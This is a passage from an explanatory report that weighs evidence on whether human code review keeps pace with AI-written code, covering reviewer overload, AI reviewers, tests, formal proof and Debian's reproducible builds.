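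The researchers then looked at bug fixes, because an author whose faulty change gets through review often has to open another pull request to fix it. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days after an AI-authored change than after another change. But these authors may simply have been busier, and someone who opens more pull requests of every kind will open more fixes too, even if their earlier code had no bugs.

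To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated the comparison with new features in place of fixes, which they call a placebo. A defect in last week's change gives nobody a reason to add a feature this week, so any rise in features should reflect only how busy the code's authors were. Features also followed AI-authored changes more often, by 4.8 points. The paper estimates the difference between the effects on fixes and features at 0.3 points, slightly less than simple subtraction would give, and at 0.6 points over 14 days. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

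This check is sensible but imprecise. A calculation from the reported p-value of 0.78 suggests that the seven-day result would also be consistent with a real increase in fixes of about two percentage points. The records don't show which files a fix touched, so a developer's repair to ten-year-old code counts against their change from last week, while a colleague's repair to that change doesn't count at all. Features may also be an imperfect placebo. If developers use AI most in the early stages of a big feature, more feature work will follow for that reason, which could mask some extra fixes.

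Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall, 2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold. The data can't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

Even 14 days is far too short for most security flaws, which can stay hidden for years, as Heartbleed did. Somebody also has to notice a fault before they can revert or fix the code. The invoice program's mistake with negative credit notes would pass both checks until a supplier sent one.

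The flat rates are still good evidence that the loss of written reviews did not cause a surge in quickly noticed faults. That fits Monperrus's claim that routine human review seldom catches serious errors. The rates could also have stayed flat because AI reviewers, which arrived as human comments became less common, caught what people would have caught.

### How reviewers describe the work

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026. Each question went to only some of the respondents. For example, 322 respondents answered the one about feeling drained.

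| Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for reviewing | 53% | 19% |
| Keeping up with the volume is harder | 56% | 22% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
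| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. One interviewee said that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

The last row of the table shows an improvement, probably because models write fuller descriptions than busy programmers do. But a good description is less useful if the author can't answer questions about it. Several interviewees said that when they commented on a colleague's code, the colleague passed the comments to an AI agent, and the code that came back still didn't address their concerns.

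These answers are opinions and rely on people's memory of how things used to be. Only 9% of those invited took part, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that many reviewers at this company feel overloaded, but the exact percentages may not hold for the company's other developers.

Respondents also agreed, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. A reviewer of the invoice program who is thinking about the purpose of the $10,000 limit might realise that a supplier could avoid it by splitting a job into four invoices, but might also skim past a comparison that lets through an invoice of exactly $10,000.

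Reviewers can turn to AI to cope with overload, and 82% of respondents had used it for reviewing. Most of those who rated it said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI in the first place, which would produce this pattern even if AI helped them. AI reviewers also add some reading, because 89% of those who responded to AI comments on pull requests said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

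*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a study of GitHub's AI reviewer, found that the tool made reviews of pull requests from people more efficient, while pull requests from bot accounts took longer to merge. If that holds elsewhere, AI reviewers help least with code from bots, the kind whose volume is growing fastest.

### Other companies and open-source projects

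The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited AI tools and a public target, so it may be an extreme case. The August version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 718 firms, using 300 million records of work, including code changes, tasks and calendar events. Both studies make use of differences in when AI was adopted, but Chen and Stratton compare firms instead of individual developers. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a November update extended the data to August 2026, with 445 million records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

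Chen and Stratton found that both coding assistants and more independent agents made programmers more productive, but that firms' software output rose by less. For agents, they trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer, more of the changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. In their model, AI speeds up coding but also changes the code's quality, so a firm can produce more drafts and still wait for someone to check them.

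The data came from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information. In an article on a preliminary version of the study, it had reported that pull requests were moving through faster in its own data. Both findings may be right, because the later finding of slower reviews concerns agents, not the simpler assistants.

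More comments and more revisions suggest that reviewers aren't rubber-stamping AI-written code, but the evidence on revisions is mixed. He and colleagues found no extra rounds for AI-authored changes, while *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. Perhaps reviewers work harder on the changes they examine but let more changes through unexamined. The figures from the company with the doubling target fit this explanation, since reviewers there left more comments on each AI-authored change but wrote comments on a smaller share of all changes.

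In another study, reported by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, much of the added code was held up between writing and release. Autonomous agents increased code output by 741%, but pull requests rose by only 65% and software releases by 20%.

LeadDev also ran a survey of 377 engineers and managers, paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit profits if companies believe they have a review bottleneck, so the first figure deserves some caution, although it agrees with the independent studies.

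Most pull requests that AI agents open in open-source projects seem to get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 such pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them and only AI reviewers for another 23%. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

But in projects that received both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of those from agents and 30.8% of those from humans. The low overall figure therefore reflects which projects agents contribute to more than how people treat an agent's code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar for projects that develop AI. Pull requests with signs of AI use got a review less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared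 once the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

The content of human comments did differ. About a quarter of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests from humans. Counting comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluate the code. It can also understate it, because Duma and colleagues had to treat any pull request without comments as unreviewed. About half of the pull requests at the company in the first study were approved silently, and under that rule those approvals would not count as human review.

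### Fatigue, habituation and automation bias

People often say that reviewers "get tired" of AI-written code, but there are at least three different ways in which attention might fail.

Fatigue comes from long or demanding work and goes away with rest. A reviewer who has read code for five hours will miss things, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the colleague is too tired to review the invoice program properly late on a Friday, they can review it on Monday instead.

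Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and it can affect a well-rested person. *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000), a robotics paper that draws on animal research, distinguishes it from fatigue by noting that a change in the stimulus restores the response. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) gives the example of safety signs in industrial workplaces, which lose people's attention unless someone changes them. Suppose the colleague has approved 20 harmless updates to the invoice program. The 21st makes the program compare only the digits in invoice numbers, but it looks like the others, so the colleague approves it too, despite being well rested.

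Automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. It could affect the first change a reviewer ever sees, because it doesn't depend on fatigue or on having reviewed many changes. For example, if an AI reviewer reports no problems with the new comparison, the colleague might decide not to read it.

Reviewers may also lack time. A reviewer who gets twice as many pull requests in the same working hours has to spend less time on each or leave some unreviewed, however alert and sceptical they are.

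*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to detect habituation. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

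Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. They may have approved more because of a growing backlog, since the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Or they may have become habituated, which the researchers think fits best because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would also draw fewer comments. The study did not measure the code's quality, and all the main agents received updates during those months.

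The study's approval rate adds to the uncertainty because it is the share of reviews that end in approval, and one pull request can have several reviews. A change approved after two rounds of comments counts as one approval in three reviews, while a change approved at once counts as one in one. Better first drafts would therefore raise the approval rate even if reviewers kept the same standards.

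Some of the evidence counts against simple fatigue. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' work rose. Tired reviewers should have become more lenient, or at least less careful, with both. However, the comparison uses monthly averages, and too few reviewers had enough data for the researchers to repeat it for each person.

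*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that people wrote fewer comments as they reviewed more, but the comments did not become noticeably vaguer or more repetitive. It used four standard measures, including how often comments referred to specific pieces of code. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers had stopped thinking about what they read.

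*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It drew on the same collection of pull requests but added a comparison group of 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among 669 developers whose projects had agents, but they also did in the comparison group. Something other than agents, such as a general pressure to move faster, may have made reviewers more lenient. The more permissive reviews conflict with the falling approval of human-written code in the other study, and neither study can explain the difference.

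There is less evidence about automation bias. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most respondents said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. In the GitHub data for January 2025, reviewers also approved agents' work less often than people's. Reviewers therefore don't seem to start out trusting AI-written code too much, but they might still put too much trust in AI-written reviews. At the company with the doubling target, AI reviews, silent human approvals and workload all increased over the same period, so the effect of AI reviews on approvals can't be separated from that of workload. The controlled study that Yang and colleagues describe comes closer to isolating the effect of AI reviews, because developers who received them tended to look where the comments pointed.

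The public data therefore show that reviewers feel tired and that many now approve more with fewer comments. The data give some reason to think that tiredness isn't the only cause, but they can't distinguish habituation from justified trust or lack of time, because nobody knows how many flaws the approved code contained.

### The 200-to-400-line rule

Programmers who worry about overloaded reviewers often recommend limiting each review to 200 to 400 lines. The advice comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. Its book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes a study at the network equipment maker Cisco, where about 50 developers did 2,500 reviews with SmartBear's tool. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines in larger changes and did poorly above 400 lines.

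The Cisco figures don't show whether reviewers paid less attention to larger changes or those changes had fewer defects per line, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose a reviewer finds two defects in a 100-line change and four in an 800-line change. That is 20 per thousand lines in the first and five in the second. If both changes had defects at the same rate, the reviewer missed at least 12 in the larger one. But large changes often contain a lot of routine or copied code, which may have fewer defects per line to find.

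Other evidence gives the rule some support. Fagan's inspection teams at IBM covered about 150 lines an hour and stopped after two hours, or about 300 lines. Rahman and colleagues found that both very large and very small pull requests needed later fixes more often, so splitting a change into tiny pieces may do harm. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they encountered overly large changes at least half the time.

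Keeping a change within the limit doesn't ensure that reviewers will find most of its defects, though. SmartBear's guidance suggests that a review of this size, done over 60 to 90 minutes, should find 70 to 90% of the defects. But in the experiments with planted flaws, which used changes of about 140 to 250 lines, reviewers often missed half of the flaws or more. A shorter change doesn't help reviewers spot a flaw if they lack the relevant knowledge, such as that MD5 is out of date.

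The rule also does not address the total volume of code, because splitting it into smaller pull requests leaves the same number of lines to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, still far below 200, while the average developer's monthly changes grew from about 5,200 lines to about 12,500. At the 125 lines an hour that Fagan recommended for preparation, one person would need 100 hours to read a month of one developer's work, up from 42. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest pace that SmartBear recommends, it would still take 25 hours.

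For the invoice company, 300 lines is a reasonable amount to review in one sitting, though two would be better. If the head of accounts starts asking for a new program every week, the company will have to limit how many changes it sends the colleague, or decide openly which ones can go live without a careful human reading. Otherwise the colleague will make that decision alone, by approving some changes without reading them carefully or telling anyone.

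## Whether tests and AI reviewers catch what people miss

If the colleague can't read every new version of the invoice program, the company can test each one and have a model review it. Both checks take little effort and can cover any amount of code. Their value depends on whether they find flaws a human reader would miss.

### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows that the program handles one input correctly. To conclude anything more, the owner has to assume that the tests resemble real use.

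Suppose the 500 old invoices are a fair sample of ordinary ones. If the program mishandles a share p of them, it passes all 500 tests with probability (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The owner can therefore be fairly confident that the program gets no more than six in 1,000 ordinary invoices wrong. That still allows 12 mistakes in a month's 2,000 invoices. The sample contains no credit notes, so the calculation puts no limit on the error rate for those.

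In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents wrote 69 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers kept the 48 versions that passed 200 random tests and ran them on a million more. On average, a version failed 387 of the million. A program that fails that rarely would pass 200 random tests about 93% of the time.

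A patch, or proposed fix, can also pass the test written for it and still be wrong. Suppose the model tries to fix the double payment by adding the JavaScript instruction `replace("-", "")` to remove hyphens before the program compares invoice numbers. The new test pays INV-1042, submits INV1042 and confirms that the program does not pay again. The test passes, but the instruction removes only the first hyphen. Another supplier uses invoice numbers like INV-2026-1042. When its reminder arrives as INV20261042, the program compares that with INV2026-1042, finds no match and pays again. A test with two hyphens would have caught the mistake, but only if someone had thought to write it.

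Such patches are common. SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench, counts a problem as solved when a patch passes its tests. Other researchers later wrote stronger tests for the same problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 2,682 of the 14,446 AI-written patches that passed the original tests (18.6%) failed the stronger ones.

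### How often AI reviewers accept a wrong patch

Shen and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers could spot such patches. They chose 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 correct, according to the stronger tests and a later recheck. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers, and gave it a pass or a fail. The reviewers had the problem report and the project's code and could run their own tests, but they couldn't use the internet or see the stronger tests.

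| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Rejections of wrong patches that named the defect | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 12 of 18 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 21 of 29 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 22 of 30 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 13 of 19 | 2.3 cents |
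| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 18 of 22 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 22 of 28 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 9 of 12 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 12 of 20 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 17 of 27 | 0.8 cents |

Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but even the best setting accepted 45% of them. If one patch in six is wrong, as in the Django data, Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. That is a large improvement for 12 cents, but about one accepted patch in 11 would still be wrong.

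Of the 205 rejections, 146 named the defect that made the patch wrong. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 also described its defect. Opus at high effort named the defect in 22 rejections and 14 acceptances, so someone who read its comments as well as its verdicts would have learned about 36 of the 55 defects, or 65%.

Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. It clearly required that behaviour for only six, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those. A Claude model made these judgments and no person checked them, but it can be hard to say whether accepting such a patch is a mistake. If the head of accounts had complained only about INV-1042, a reviewer could fairly say that the patch met the request, even though the supplier with two hyphens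 would still get paid twice.

Yang and colleagues instead measured whether an AI reviewer mentioned a known bug among its five most important comments. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes were merged and missed the other half, which were found later. Claude Opus 5 mentioned 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, mentioned only 36.4% of the missed bugs.

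This is the best evidence that AI reviewers catch what people miss. But the projects were public, and models may have seen some of their later fixes in training. On 800 changes from two large private codebases, the reviewers' scores dropped by as much as 25.5%. One reason was that only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the public ones. Human reviewers of Chromium OS also had trouble with flaws that depended on the rest of the program. The invoice program is private too, but a model can read all 300 lines at once.

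AI reviewers can also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judge that correct code fails its requirements, and *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of hardware designs in which models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Instructions may explain part of the difference. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, which probably made them more lenient.

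### The changes Meta accepts without a person

Meta uses an AI reviewer as one of several checks in RADAR, its system for deciding which code changes can be merged without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR as a series of filters. A change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

The filters depend on where the change came from. If a conventional tool makes the same mechanical edit in many places, Meta can approve the tool once and accept all its edits. If a model writes changes from a stored set of instructions, those instructions need a 60-day record of no incidents in live systems and few changes that people rejected or undid. A statistical model then scores each change for risk. Only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% if the instructions are on a trusted list. For code written by people,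 the usual limit is the safest 5%.

A language model reads the changes that remain. A change passes only if the model places every part of it in a safe category, such as removing unused code, adding log messages or editing documentation, and reports a confidence of at least eight out of ten. If the model finds any sign of a bug or a security flaw, the change goes to a person. AI-written changes that pass still wait for a set time before they are merged, so that somebody can object.

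RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when the paper appeared. Engineers undid the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. The median review took 35% less time. The paper also reports that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%.

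The low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because Meta gave it the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give the example that flagging the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate, before anyone had reviewed either group. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents by hand, and the footnote appears to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review was preventing few incidents among these changes, and Meta lost little protection by dropping it.

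The invoice program would probably not qualify. RADAR excludes code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting, which would likely cover a listed company's program for paying suppliers.

### What an AI review does to the person who reads it

The company could instead give the AI's comments to the colleague as a starting point. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, the study that Yang and colleagues cite. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers started a third of the reviews without any comments, a third with a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), and a third with a list of every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as AI-written.

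ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch. The developers with ChatGPT's reviews reported more problems overall, 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. ChatGPT had missed some serious bugs, including a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

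The AI's comments also narrowed where developers looked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371 and mostly kept to the places it had pointed out. Even developers with the complete list saved no significant time, because they had to check each item against the code.

GPT-4 is now an old model. A colleague who starts from a review that identifies two-thirds of the flaws will probably do better than one who starts from a review that identifies 42%. But the remaining flaws will be in places the AI didn't mention, where the colleague is less likely to look. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, and adding those that human reviewers had caught raised the total to 82.1%. The human reviewers had not seen Claude's comments, and they might have added less if they had started from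 them.

People and models tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 179 pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human comments, but about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no significant fall in the number of human comments after an AI reviewer was introduced, so people don't always leave reviewing to the AI.

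Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for AI agents in general. The invoice company could do this at no extra cost. The colleague would read the 300 lines, write down any concerns and then open the AI's comments.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

If the model that wrote the invoice program also reviews it, the model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Monperrus acknowledges this risk while arguing that AI can replace most human review. Two reviewers who each miss 45% of flaws would together miss about 20% if their misses were unrelated, but 45% if they always missed the same ones.

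Part of the problem may come from the conversation in which the model wrote the code. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected identical errors that seemed to come from someone else. The average rate of this "blind spot" across 14 open models was 64.5%. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song found that reviewing the code in a new session, without its history, worked only slightly better than reviewing it in the original conversation, and the difference could have been chance.

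Song also tested switching models between reviews, using 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 56 errors, and a second review by the same model brought the total to 64. When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, the total was 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been better at finding errors. The study is also weak because Song could not check some of the records against the models' original output, and because errors were counted as found by an automatic matching rule.

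*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that the reviewer's ability matters. For each of 116 programming problems, one model wrote a solution, and a reviewer read it without running it and submitted a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
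|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Reviewing its own programs helped GPT-5.5, which fixed 21 and broke six, but not Claude, which fixed three and broke three others. Using a different model as the reviewer did harm when that model was the weaker programmer, as when GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13. The invoice company could avoid this damage by letting the AI reviewer comment on the program but not edit it.

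Programs by different models also tend to fail on the same inputs. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected 12 models' solutions to 224 problems and took a majority vote among five programs at a time. Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

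In the missile experiment, two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using another model doesn't remove this problem, because every version started from the same specification.

Two checks can share a mistake even when no AI is involved. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a program that processes a satellite catalogue and whose two checks used the same table of status codes. The table gave the wrong meaning for some codes, so both checks gave the same wrong answer. Somebody found the error by going back to the catalogue's own definitions.

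An AI reviewer that receives only the code has nothing like those definitions to check it against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reviewer "checks the code against itself, not against intent". The invoice company should therefore give its reviewer the original request. Because the request doesn't mention split jobs, the company should perhaps also include a clerk's description of how suppliers behave.

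### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tries and a review depends on what the reviewer notices. Somebody first writes a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program always meets the specification, and a separate program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, which makes proof the strongest substitute for reading code. It also works well with AI because the checker rejects any step that a model gets wrong.

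In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One person reading at 125 lines an hour, the rate Fagan recommended for preparing to inspect software, would need 136,000 hours, or about 68 years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

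A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, but not whether the theorem in the file is the one people meant, so somebody has to read the formal statement to confirm that. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. If the Lean version had defined that function wrongly or left out some of the points, the computer would have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. But the statement and its definitions are tiny compared with the proof, so experts can examine them word by word.

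Proved software needs the same kind of reading, and its specifications are often harder to get right. Suppose the invoice company asks for a proof that the program never approves an invoice of $10,000 or more. The proof would cover every amount, including ones no tester would think of. But a program that approves a credit note for minus $50,000 would still satisfy this specification, and so would a program that approves nothing. A proof that the program never pays two invoices with the same number would have succeeded for the first version, which treated INV-1042 and INV1042 as different numbers.

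The company can add a rule that amounts must be greater than zero. Split jobs are harder to handle, because the specification would have to limit the total paid for any one job, and the invoice files don't record which orders belong together. A proof checker can't determine whether four orders from one supplier in the same week count as one job, so the people who run the accounts would have to decide.

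A model can help write the specification as well as the program, but it may then build the same misunderstanding into both. The colleague would still have less to read, perhaps half a page of rules instead of 300 lines of JavaScript. The head of accounts, who knows the suppliers but can't read code, could go through the rules in plain English with the colleague and ask what each one would do with a credit note.

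## Whether the running program is the one that was reviewed

The tests, the AI reviewer and the colleague all examine source code, but the server runs a package that a build machine made from it. The company can easily confirm that the server has the right package by comparing the file's hash with the one on record. It should do this each time the program starts, to catch any later edits to the file. Confirming that the package came from the approved 300 lines is harder. The company can either build the program again and compare the results, or rely on a signed record of the original build.

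### Building the program twice

Checking a build by repeating it takes four steps:

1. Fix the source. The owner identifies the approved version by its hash, and the lockfile identifies the outside packages.
2. Record the environment. This includes the versions of the build tool and operating system, the settings and the exact commands.
3. Build independently. Somebody else recreates that environment on a machine that the original build machine can't influence, and runs the same commands.
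4. Compare the hashes of the two finished packages.

Debian does this for tens of thousands of packages. Whenever one of its machines builds a package, it also writes a small file that records the version of every tool and library the build needed, along with hashes of the source and the finished packages (Levsen, 2015, *Stretching reproducible builds*). A separate service reads that file, recreates the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the copy that Debian gives its users. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, urges other people to run the same service, so that nobody has to trust his results alone.

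Two builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. The most common cause is the recorded build time. If the build tool writes "built on 3 December at 14:02" into the invoice package, a second build the next morning will have a different hash, even though its instructions are the same. heise's *Debian 14* also lists random build IDs and file order, which can change if the tool joins files in the order the disk lists them. Levsen also mentions the name of the build folder. Developers can remove most of these differences by using a standard date and sorting the files.

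Harmless differences matter because they can hide harmful ones. Comparing hashes shows only that two files differ, so it can't distinguish a changed date from a backdoor. Someone then has to compare the contents, and people who have traced 20 mismatches to a changed date may not look closely at the next one.

If the hashes of the two builds match, the original build machine added nothing that the second machine didn't also add. To slip something in unnoticed, an attacker would have had to tamper with both machines in the same way. Levsen points out that a match doesn't make the program safe, because insecure source code produces an insecure program every time.

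A match is also less informative if the two builds share a weakness. If the colleague rebuilds the program with the same infected copy of the build tool, the hashes will match even though both packages are bad. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki raise this problem in a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises in its June report, and propose recording which files a build opens so that others can check whether it used the intended tools.

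Finally, the second builder has to start from the code that people reviewed. Part of the xz backdoor was in the released source files but not in the repository, so a faithful rebuild of the release would have included it. Matching a release to its place in the repository can be hard. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study by Yan Li and colleagues of 2,984 popular Python packages. Version labels in the repository seemed to lead to the right code for 85% of them. For the rest, an auditor would have had to search more than 10 million repository changes. The researchers' method, which compares the contents of files, cut that number to under 65,000. Debian has a newer service for this step, Debaudit, which, according to longform.social, checks the source packages themselves.

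### Debian's rule and its exceptions

New versions of Debian packages normally enter a branch called unstable, then move to one called testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced on 10 May 2026 that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The day before, Debian's software had started blocking new packages from testing if the rebuilding service can't reproduce them, as well as new versions of packages already in testing if they are no longer reproducible.

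The rule exempts packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible. Levsen explains that the release team wants every package to be reproducible but doesn't yet consider a failure serious enough to remove a package. On the day the rule took effect, he gave these figures for forky (the future Debian 14) and trixie (the current stable release). The "amd64" rows cover packages for the processors in most PCs and servers.

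| Packages | Share reproduced | Source packages with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, amd64 | 97.2% | 512 |
| Forky, any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Trixie, amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| Trixie, any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| Trixie security updates, amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

Security updates, which a company may need to install within hours, had the lowest share. But there are few of them, so a handful of failures changes the percentage a lot.

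Debian packages also undergo a harder test, which varies the conditions between builds to find anything that might cause a difference. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds listed 95.4% of forky's amd64 packages as passing and 3.3% as building differently. Most of the rest failed to build. Gevers says in a follow-up message that the rule uses the easier test because it shows whether anyone can reproduce the programs users actually run, which is what matters to them.

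Developers who can't fix a package may ask the release team for an exception. Debian (2026) publishes one team member's list, which in late November had a single standing exception, for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The member had also granted and closed dozens of temporary exceptions, including some for versions of the compilers GCC 15 and 16, the languages Python and Java, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and could run the invoice program. Not every exception means a rebuild failed, since a few notes record only that a test result had not arrived.

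One exception shows a conflict between reproducibility and speed. It covered a package of basic commands whose developers use profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler measures trial runs of a program and uses the results to make it faster. Because the measurements can vary between builds, the finished program can too. The release team member let the package through because the issue "needs broader discussion".

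A user can be stricter than Debian. The June report from Reproducible Builds describes repro-threshold, a tool that blocks the installation of a package until a chosen number of independent rebuilders have confirmed it. With a threshold of two, an attacker would have to compromise Debian's build machine and both rebuilders. But the tool also blocks a package if any of its dependencies fails, and in Levsen's example, 60 of the 2,268 packages on one computer were not reproducible. The owner of that computer would have to make exceptions too, or do without some software.

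### Rebuilding other software, and rebuilding it later

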